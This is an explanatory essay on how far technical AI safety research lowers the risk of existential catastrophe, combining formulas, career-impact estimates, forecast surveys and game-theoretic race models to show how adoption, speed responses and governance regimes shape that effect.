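# How much technical AI safety research changes the odds of existential catastrophe, and how that depends on governance

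## The question, and four things the answer depends on

Technical AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, and on measuring and limiting the harm those systems can do. The companies that build the most capable systems do some of this research, as do universities, non-profits and government institutes. Many of the people who do or fund it think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its future, and they hope the research will make this less likely.

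How much the research lowers the odds of catastrophe depends partly on people outside it. A safeguard lowers risk only if developers use it, and a developer who trusts a new safeguard may decide to build faster. So the same finding could lower risk where rules restrain every developer, but do little or even raise it in an unrestrained race. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (2026) defends the worst of these possibilities ("p doom" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, takes the other side. In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he supports serious efforts to slow AI down when safety requires it, but rejects the view that the field should more or less drop technical work and campaign for a slowdown instead.

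### Terms

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. An existential catastrophe occurs when either happens. Extinction is the clearest case, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists others, such as an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. A takeover by AI systems would also count if humanity lost most of its potential as a result. Someone living just after a takeover could not be sure it was permanent, which is one reason Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value.

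Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Bostrom uses it to explain why tiny changes in existential risk might matter. He supposes that Earth alone could support at least $10^{16}$ future lives. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth $10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$, or a hundred million, lives. This calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that future lives count as much as present ones. Greaves notes that extinction is not nearly so bad on some views in population ethics. On Bostrom's assumptions, a project that raises the risk by the same amount does harm on the same scale.

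The probabilities here are degrees of belief. There is no record of past existential catastrophes to calculate a frequency from, so Bostrom takes the relevant probability to be the one an ideally reasonable observer would assign given today's evidence.

A governance regime is the set of rules, agreements and competitive pressures under which developers decide how fast and how safely to build AI. In a race, each developer sets its own pace and gains by finishing before the others. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Critch and Krueger, describes an unsafe race, in which two teams seeking wealth or power take risks that society would call irresponsible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all lead competition to a different outcome.

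A common rule is a limit on speed or risk that binds every developer at once. Carlsmith's example is a law that forbids a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. A cautious developer can also slow down alone, but only until its lead runs out, unless it is willing to fall behind. In February 2026 the world was well short of a common rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

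### The formula

Suppose that the world ends up in one of several regimes, and write $p(g)$ for the probability of regime $g$. Let $T$ be the stock of safety knowledge, and let $R(g,T)$ be the probability of existential catastrophe if regime $g$ comes about with that stock. Total risk is then

$$R_{\text{total}}(T) = \sum_g p(g)\,R(g,T).$$

In words: take the risk in each regime, weight it by the chance of that regime, and add up.

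To see what more research does, it helps to open up $R(g,T)$. Let $u_g$ be the amount of safety knowledge that developers in regime $g$ use, and $s_g$ the speed at which they build, so that $R(g,T) = r_g(u_g, s_g)$. Risk falls as $u_g$ rises. It normally rises with $s_g$, because faster building leaves less time for testing and repair. Both may change when $T$ grows, and so may the probabilities of the regimes. Differentiating with respect to $T$ gives

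$$\frac{dR_{\text{total}}}{dT} = \sum_g p(g)\left[\frac{\partial r_g}{\partial u_g}\frac{du_g}{dT} + \frac{\partial r_g}{\partial s_g}\frac{ds_g}{dT}\right] + \sum_g \frac{dp(g)}{dT}\,R(g,T).$$

This is the marginal effect of research: the change in risk from a little more of it, given what is already being done. A negative number is good news. It depends on four things:

- how good the research is, $\partial r_g/\partial u_g$, meaning how far risk falls when developers use a little more of it;
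- adoption, $du_g/dT$, meaning how much of the new knowledge developers put into practice;
- the speed response, $ds_g/dT$, meaning how developers change their pace once the knowledge exists;
- the effect on the regime, $dp(g)/dT$, meaning whether the research makes a race or a common rule more likely.

Poor adoption can shrink the effect to zero, but on this formula it cannot turn a benefit into a harm. For that, developers have to speed up, or a worse regime has to become more likely. (The formula does simplify here. It treats the developers in a regime as one body, and if only the careful ones adopt a costly measure, the careless ones may take the lead.)

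### Quality and adoption

$T$ is several quantities rather than one. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored existing fields by how much they help to prevent existential catastrophe. He gave 8 out of 10 to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and 1 to preference learning, in which a system works out what a person wants. He called the scores entirely subjective. They reflect a worry that alignment research, which tries to get a system to do what some person or institution wants, mostly studies one system serving one person, while the danger arises in a society with many systems and many people.

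Developers still have to adopt good research, and the usual obstacle is the speed, money or usefulness they give up by using a safety measure. Researchers often call this loss the alignment tax. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides it into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. Leike would measure it by the extra computing needed to make up the loss, so a model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. A development tax is the staff time, computing and human feedback that alignment requires. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, he guessed that this was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay in release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about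 three once OpenAI had the tools and data ready.

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch suppliers so easily. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that a company delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, and that countries may face a similar choice if they believe others are not taking comparable measures.

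But the tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. A developer in a race would adopt a technique like that at once, out of self-interest. The figures are from around the time ChatGPT was released, and they measure everyday helpfulness, which is very different from preventing a takeover. Still, they show that a race need not block adoption, and that researchers have some influence over adoption because they can work on reducing a safeguard's tax as well as making it more effective.

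### The speed response

A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. This is called risk compensation. When a safety improvement makes each risky step less dangerous, people may take more risk, which can cancel some or all of the safety gain, or leave them less safe than before.

Wei Dai makes a closely related argument in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025). Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them. Others are illegible because they are obscure or fall in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, so solving it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the problems leaders haven't noticed. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

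Several readers replied that leaders do not wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. This is a serious objection. If nobody is waiting for a problem to be solved, solving it cannot speed anyone up by ending the wait. Dai's mechanism should therefore be strongest among cautious developers, who do hold back, and weakest in a race where everyone already goes as fast as they can. Racing developers might still speed up for another reason, if they fear a catastrophe themselves and had been weighing that fear against the rewards of winning.

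*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) placed participants in a two-player contest between safe and unsafe development and varied the maximum private risk across three treatments. Its headline finding is that players turn to unsafe development when they fall behind. To the extent that real developers behave the same way, a safety finding that changes the danger but not who is ahead would affect their speed less than Dai fears. However, participants in a stylised game are weak evidence of how the boards of AI companies would behave.

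### Changing the regime

Research may also affect which governance regime comes about. Critch considers this the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety. A legislature or professional body will usually impose a standard only if it looks technically achievable. Companies can argue that nobody could meet the standard while the necessary methods are ten years away, but that is harder to argue once the methods exist. If this is right, a published technique can lower risk even while no developer uses it, because it makes a common rule easier to pass. Critch adds that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

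Research could also make a rule less likely by reassuring policymakers. Dai's argument covers them as well as company leaders, and a government that sees the visible problems solved may feel less need for a rule. The larger effect probably differs from one finding to the next. Proof that a danger is real and measurable seems more likely to help get a rule adopted than a patch that makes the danger look resolved.

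### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and serve only to show how the parts combine. A cautious regime has a probability of 30%, and a programme of research cuts the risk there from 20% to 15%. A race has a probability of 70%, and the same programme cuts the risk there from 60% to 58%. The reduction in total risk is

$$0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 2 = 1.5 + 1.4 = 2.9 \text{ percentage points.}$$

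Now let the racing developers respond by speeding up, until the risk in the race reaches 63%.

| | Risk in cautious regime (30%) | Risk in race (70%) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new research | 20% | 60% | 48.0% |
| New research, same speed | 15% | 58% | 45.1% |
| New research, faster race | 15% | 63% | 48.6% |

The research has now raised total risk by 0.6 points, although its quality hasn't changed. It raises total risk only when risk in the race exceeds about 62.1%, which is above the 60% at which the race started. Developers would therefore have to give up more safety for speed than the research gave them, and by enough to cancel its benefit in the cautious regime as well. If they gave up exactly what they gained, returning risk in the race to 60%, the research would still cut total risk by 1.5 points.

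A small change in the probability of each regime can matter as much as the speed-up. With the faster race, risk is 48 points higher in the race regime than in the cautious one, so each point of probability that moves from the race to the cautious regime lowers total risk by 0.48 points. If the research also raised the probability of the cautious regime from 30% to 31.25%, total risk would return to 48%.

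### Points, proportions and margins

Before the speed-up, the research cut the risk by a quarter in the cautious regime and by a thirtieth in the race. In absolute terms the cuts were 5 points and 2 points, and after weighting by probability they were almost equal. Someone who says that safety research "works less well in a race" may be right about the relative reduction but wrong about where most of the benefit lies, because the race has more risk to remove. If the research had also cut the risk in the race by a quarter, that cut would have been 15 points and would have lowered the total risk by 10.5 points.

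For comparison, Carlsmith assumes a risk of about 0.1% a year from existential catastrophes unrelated to AI. A gain of 2.9 percentage points roughly equals 29 years of that risk.

The 2.9 points are the effect of a whole programme. If a thousand people carried it out, each contributed 0.0029 points on average, but that average is a poor guide to what one more person would add. The first thousand may have taken the easy problems, or companies may be about to do the work anyway. Critch rated research on robustness, which keeps systems reliable when conditions change, as barely neglected because companies need robust systems before they can sell products. In a field like that, the average effect per person can be large even though one more person would add almost nothing.

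Leike considers the possibility that alignment has a single lasting solution, which costs some amount $X$ to find, and that humanity can raise at most $Y$ before it is too late. A little more money or a slightly cheaper method could decide the outcome if $X$ and $Y$ are nearly equal, but would hardly change it if $Y$ is far above or far below $X$.

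## Estimates of what one more safety researcher achieves

Several people considering a career in AI safety have tried to calculate how much one more researcher lowers the risk of existential catastrophe. Their estimates range from about 0.01 to nearly 300 microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe, or 0.0001 percentage points. Nobody has measured the effect, so the estimates differ almost entirely because their assumptions do.

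### The microdoom model

The author of one model assumes that 100,000 safety workers would cut the risk by 20 percentage points compared with none. The cut grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so each doubling of the field achieves the same amount and each new person achieves slightly less than the one before. With $n$ people at work, a formula that fits this description is

$$\text{cut in risk} = 0.20 \times \frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln(100{,}001)}.$$

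The author's companion models use a workforce of 350. At that size, one more person adds

$$0.20 \times \frac{\ln 352-\ln 351}{\ln 100{,}001} \approx 0.000049,$$

or 49 microdooms, which matches the published answer.

The estimate depends little on the "ideal" workforce of 100,000, since raising that to 10 million lowers the estimate only to 35 microdooms. It depends much more on the current workforce. A September 2025 count found about 1,100 people in the field, roughly 600 of them technical, and using 1,100 lowers the estimate to 16 microdooms. The estimate is also proportional to the 20 points, for which the author offers no evidence.

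The logarithm gives odd results when the number of safety workers is near zero. The formula implies that the first worker cut the risk by 1.2 points and the first 350 cut it by 10.2, more than half of what 100,000 could do. The curve may be reasonable for growth from 350 people to 1,000 but badly wrong about how much the first few achieved.

The same analysis includes two other models. If growth from 350 researchers to 10,000 reduces the risk linearly by 10 percentage points, each added researcher contributes about 10 microdooms. If instead the existing 350 have already reduced it by 10 points, and a tenth of them produced 90% of that reduction, the mean contribution is 286 microdooms, but the median is only 31 and even the 90th percentile is below the mean.

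### The 2026 calculator

A first-year university student published a more sceptical calculation in 2026, with a spreadsheet in which readers can change the inputs. It expresses the value of a safety career as an equivalent donation to the charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends for saving lives cheaply. The main defaults are:

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
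| Relative fall in risk per doubling of cumulative research | 5% |
| One new graduate's output before advanced AI arrives | 1.7 researcher-years |
| The whole field's output | about 15,000 researcher-years |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life by donation | $4,000 |

The graduate adds 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000, which is $\ln(1+1.7/15{,}000)/\ln 2 \approx 0.000164$ of a doubling. If each doubling cuts the risk by 5%, the risk falls by about 8.2 millionths of its value. Multiplying by the 0.75% risk and the 30% share gives 0.018 microdooms. With 90 billion people at stake, that is about 1,660 expected lives saved, equivalent to $6.6 million in donations.

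The published total is $13.6 million, about twice as much, so the spreadsheet presumably uses at least one input that differs from the description. The student has since warned that some of the numbers are probably wrong. The 0.75% certainly was. It was supposed to reflect the views of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%.

That correction multiplies the result by 33. Published values for this input vary more than for any other, from the 0.38% that one group of forecasters gave to Samotsvety's 25%, and the result ranges from $3.4 million to $221 million accordingly. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today divides the default result by 11. People in these discussions suggest values between 3% and 10% for the fall in risk per doubling, which changes the result by a factor of 3.3. But that range is narrow only because few people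 have offered a figure. Someone who thinks research on current systems will be useless for future ones would set the fall in risk close to zero, which makes the result close to zero whatever the other inputs are.

The gap between 49 microdooms and 0.018 looks enormous, but it comes from three differences.

| | Microdoom model | 2026 calculator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk per doubling | 1.2 points | 0.0375 points | 32 |
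| Part of a doubling that one person adds | 0.41% | 0.016% | 25 |
| Share of the work nobody else would do | 100% | 30% | 3.3 |
| One person's effect, in microdooms | 49 | 0.018 | about 2,700 |

The first ratio mostly reflects disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The second arises because the microdoom model adds a whole career to a tiny field, while the calculator adds less than two years of work to everything the field produces.

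### Average and marginal effects

In 2022 another prospective researcher tabulated the value of a safety career under different views about AI and the long-term future. In scenarios where safety work plausibly matters, they assumed that alignment researchers collectively had a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. They concluded that the career looks poor only to someone who is confident of several things at once, such as that the field will be well staffed, that its work will very probably be useless, and that humanity will soon go extinct anyway.

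A reader objected that this is an average effect rather than a marginal one, since 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 have. Under the microdoom formula, for example, the first 350 people contribute an average of 291 microdooms each, while the next person contributes 49.

The table's author accepted the point and added a correction for diminishing returns from additional researchers. Users set the rate by estimating how much of its effect the field would lose if it were half its size. If it would lose 30%, one more researcher adds about 38% as much as the average researcher.

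Another quick estimate, of what an hour of safety work is worth, has the same weakness. The best guess is a 50% chance that the field cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, divided among 2,500 people, or 10 microdooms each. The low estimate is a 1% chance of a cut of 1 percentage point, divided among 10,000 people, or 0.01 microdooms each. Both figures are averages, so the marginal figures would be lower if returns diminish.

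The reader who objected to the 2022 table proposed assuming that each doubling of cumulative, quality-adjusted effort cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage, perhaps 5–10%. Eight doublings, a 256-fold increase in effort, would then remove 34% of the risk at 5% per doubling and 57% at 10%. This is a sensible way to handle diminishing returns, but the percentages were a guess in a discussion thread. The 5% in the 2026 calculator comes from that guess, because the student could find nothing better.

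Another reader doubted that returns to adding researchers follow a smooth curve. A brilliant researcher may have no chance of solving alignment alone, but an organisation built around that person might. As such a team grows, returns increase, and one more person can contribute more than the average member. Safety research probably has thresholds like this, although someone deciding whether to join the field will rarely know how near the next one is.

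### How likely is catastrophe to begin with?

Published estimates of the baseline risk differ so much that the choice of estimate can dominate any calculation that uses one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers it effectively zero. Group estimates are less extreme. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023, 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and 80 subject experts discussed their forecasts with each other but did not converge. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 found a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, with higher answers to some wordings of the question.

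The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert gave 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Leaders of organisations that work on existential risk are more pessimistic. In February 2026, 59 of them who had signed up for a meeting in the field gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

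| Group | Outcome by 2100, unless stated | Median or group estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| Subject experts, tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey (no common date) | Extinction or similarly severe outcome | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2% |
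| Forecasting Research Institute experts, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 10% |
| Existential-risk leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 25% |

These groups were forecasting different things. The panel's question includes disasters that are not existential, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population, and it excludes a takeover in which few people die. Also, people rarely come to lead an organisation devoted to existential risk unless they already think the risk is high.

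In the leaders' survey, respondents chose up to three areas that most need significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices. So people can believe that the danger is very large and still prefer to spend the next dollar on something other than technical work. A critic replied that the organisers had mostly invited people with a shared outlook and had circulated memos promoting some of the same priorities, which makes the ranking weak evidence of what the wider field thinks.

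All these forecasts include guesses about governance. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will have restricted an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. A baseline risk of 5% may therefore be an average of a much lower risk under strict rules and a much higher one without them.

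### The logistic success curve

If each doubling of research removes 5% of the risk, a doubling does the most good when the risk is highest. At a risk of 95%, it lowers the risk by 4.75 percentage points. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thinks humanity will very probably fail to survive advanced AI, instead uses a "logistic success curve". The phrase also appears in the title of MIRI's dialogue about building secure systems, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*.

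Let $p$ be the probability that humanity avoids catastrophe. The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On the logistic curve, useful work adds to the log-odds, and $p$ follows from them:

$$x=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dx}=p(1-p).$$

Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65. How much this changes the probability $p$ depends on its starting value, because the slope of $p$ with respect to log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=50\%$ and close to zero near 0% and 100%.

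| Chance of success before | After a push of 0.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points |

Yudkowsky thinks the current chance of survival is so close to zero that even doubling it would take it, in his words, "from 0% to 0%". He suggests measuring progress in log-odds instead, so that good work counts equally whatever the starting probability.

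The logarithmic model describes how much progress more people make, and the logistic curve describes how much that progress changes the outcome, so the two are compatible. If each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount $b$ to the log-odds, it reduces the risk $r=1-p$ by a fraction of roughly $b(1-r)$. This fraction is almost constant when $r$ is small, so for a sceptic, who thinks the risk is small, the logistic curve and the fixed 5–10% rule nearly agree.

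The logistic curve and the 5% rule give very different results when the risk is very high. With $b=0.1$, a doubling is worth 2.5 points at a risk of 50%, the same as under the 5% rule. At a risk of 95%, the logistic curve gives only half a point, about a tenth of what the 5% rule gives. Multiplying by a fixed percentage may therefore mislead anyone who enters a very high risk into a career calculator.

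Governance enters through the starting point. If an unrestrained race leaves a 5% chance of success and a common rule would raise it to 50%, the rule makes the same push four times as valuable. If the rule would raise the chance to 95% by itself, the push would be worth less than it was in the race. So research and governance can strengthen each other or compete, depending on how far governance alone would get. (This supposes that the research gives the same push in both cases, and if racing developers ignore it, the push there is smaller.)

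When the starting chance of success is uncertain, the expected gain from extra work comes mostly from the possibility that the chance is near 50%. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Raising the log-odds by 0.5 then adds 6.4 percentage points on average, nearly all from the 50% case. So a pessimist who isn't certain has a reason to choose work that helps if the situation is better than it looks. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* shares the aim of maximising the log-odds of survival but rejects Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity" as a demotivating way to pursue it. In card games, an out is a card that could still win the game. Yudkowsky worries that people who pin their hopes on one convenient possibility stop dealing with the world as it is, and are then badly placed to use whatever luck does come. His warning seems right about plans that need one particular miracle,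 but it has less force against work that would help across many of the less hopeless cases.

### What the reduction is worth

Bostrom valued a millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives by assuming that humanity has a vast future if it avoids catastrophe. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks what happens if the danger never goes away. He uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century that humanity survives has the same value $v$ and every century carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

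$$V = v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+\dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

If we remove this century's risk but leave later risks unchanged, humanity is certain to get $v$ and ends the century with the same prospects as before, worth $V$. The total is $v+V$, so the gain is $v$, the value of one century, however large the risk was. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ gains $fv$. An absolute cut of $a$ gains $av/r$, which is smaller when the risk in every century is higher. At a 20% risk per century, the microdoom model's 49 microdooms are worth about 0.000245 centuries, or nine days of human civilisation. That is a lot for one career, but far less than Bostrom's figure.

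Many people who think the risk is high would reply that humanity is living through a "time of perils": the danger is great now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. For this case Thorstad assumes $N$ dangerous centuries at risk $r$, followed by a lower risk forever. If $V_{\text{safe}}$ is the value of living in the safer world, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ gains

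$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right]+r(1-r)^{N-1}fV_{\text{safe}}.$$

Most of the value usually comes from the second term. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% relative cut is worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity probably won't reach safety even with the cut.

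Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far or so soon. He thinks that hopes of humanity growing wiser lack detail, and that settling other planets mainly protects against natural disasters, which most pessimists consider a small part of total risk. He finds more promising the economic argument that as societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. But he points out that safety is a global public good, which each country would rather leave to others. Safety technology may also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could be used to send one towards Earth.

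He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the other risks. Many people who work on AI safety treat this as the central case. If AI settles humanity's prospects once and for all, for good or ill, then $N$ is close to one and the reduction could be worth a great deal. How likely that is depends on facts about AI that the model doesn't cover.

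Another reply is that the value of $r$ is uncertain. Suppose the risk per century is constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. Humanity then has a 1/2 chance of dying out in the first century, a 1/3 chance in the second if it survives the first, and a $1/(n+1)$ chance in the $n$th if it survives until then. The chance falls because each century survived is evidence that the true risk is low. On these assumptions the expected number of future centuries is infinite, so it matters a great deal whether $r$ is known. But the infinity comes from giving some weight to risks arbitrarily close to zero, and a prior that implies a 1/2 chance of extinction this century is hardly realistic.

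### Spending, if only living people count

A large future isn't necessary to justify large efforts. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, counts only people who are alive now. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety policies, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American, more than a year of GDP per person. How much to spend then depends on how well the spending works. If society spends a share $x$ of GDP each year, the remaining risk in Jones's model is

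$$\delta(x)=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi e^{-kx}\right],$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending and $\varphi$ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove. The rate $k$ comes from an assumption about what a year's entire GDP would buy. In the baseline, $\delta_0$ is a one-off risk of 1% after ten years, $\varphi$ is 50%, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which makes $k$ about 6.9.

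With those numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If money could remove only 20% of the risk, the optimal share of GDP falls to 5.9%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The average optimal share was 8.1%, but in about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

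Jones's two assumptions about effectiveness are no better grounded than the career calculators' 5% per doubling. He chose them as plausible midpoints and varied them, and Gilson (2026), an account of the work for Stanford's business school, quotes him as unable to say exactly what the right number is. His curve also gives very different results from logarithmic returns when a field is small. If current spending is 0.01% of GDP, doubling it removes only about 0.035% of the risk on his curve, compared with 5% under the calculators' rule. Spending can still be justified despite this disagreement, because so many lives are at stake that even weak returns may be worth the money. But the disagreement matters a great deal to an individual, because under logarithmic returns the early researchers do most of the good, while on Jones's curve the field has to become enormous before it makes much difference.

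### Adoption and governance in the calculations

None of the career calculations has a separate figure for whether developers use the research. All three versions of the microdoom model calculate the fall in risk directly from the number of workers. The hourly estimate combines every factor into one chance of success, and the 2026 calculator combines them into the 5% per doubling. The calculator's 30% concerns whether someone else would have done the work, not whether anyone acts on it.

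These estimates don't distinguish between governance regimes either. The 2022 table comes closest. Its notes include separate probabilities for one team or several developing human-level AI, and a warning that misalignment is most dangerous in wartime, but the table uses the same 10% chance that researchers avert disaster in all these cases. Jones has a single decision-maker choose spending for everyone, which amounts to assuming a common rule. He acknowledges that AI companies impose risks on other people and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

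The omission can change the answer substantially. For example, research that lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.5 when developers adopt it fully would cut a 20% risk in a cautious regime by 6.8 points and a 60% risk in a race by 12.4 points. If racing developers adopt only enough of it to get a quarter of that reduction in log-odds, the cut in the race shrinks to 3 points, even if no one speeds up.

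A commenter on the 2026 calculator thought its biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm, and argued that much past work had sped up AI by making it easier to sell. The student suggested a 90% chance that each doubling cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, for an average cut of 8%. That would be reasonable if harm were a matter of luck, but if research does harm mainly by making AI easier to sell, the odds depend on what a researcher works on and whether developers are free to use the gain to develop AI faster. A prospective researcher can find out something about both.

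## A race in which each team chooses how safe to be

Whether developers use a safety gain to move faster depends on what they get by finishing first, and game theory gives an exact answer for very simple races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each choosing how careful to be. The model leaves out safety research, but it is easy to add, and some kinds of research then make the race more dangerous.

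### The model

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's $s$ is also the chance that its AI works as intended, and the other teams' precautions don't affect that chance. With probability $1-s$ there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

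A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. At $e=0$ they don't care who wins, at $e=0.4$ a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster, and at $e=1$ it is just as bad.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. When $\mu$ is small, a team can overtake almost any other by skimping on safety, but when $\mu$ is large, the teams usually differ too much in capability for skimping to help much. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

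### Information, enmity and the number of teams

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose they all choose $s$, and one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $es$ more than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

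$$\frac{es}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or $s=1$ if this comes to more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s=x/(en-e+1)$, again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on how far ahead it is. With $\mu=2$, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

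| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does knowing how capable the other teams are. If each team knows only its own capability, a disaster can happen only if the winner is weak, and therefore every other team is too. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader skimps on safety if the runner-up is close behind.

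There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity and $\mu$ are both low. When teams know only their own strength and $\mu$ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because the best of many teams is rarely weak. With $\mu=5$ and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts it from 3.0% to 1.3%.

The 2013 result about information matters for safety research because some of that research measures what AI systems can do, and published measurements help rivals work out who is ahead. But the 2013 model assumes that even the tiniest lead guarantees victory, as Emery, Park and Trager (2022) point out in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They add luck to a two-team race and find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are still very likely to decide the outcome. When luck matters more,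 teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from teams that learn they are close. Real AI development involves plenty of luck, so the 2013 result is a poor reason to keep measurements secret.

In Emery and colleagues' model, the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. This usually raises the risk, because the loser tends to be the weaker team, which cuts more corners on safety, and because each team is tempted to leave safety to the other.

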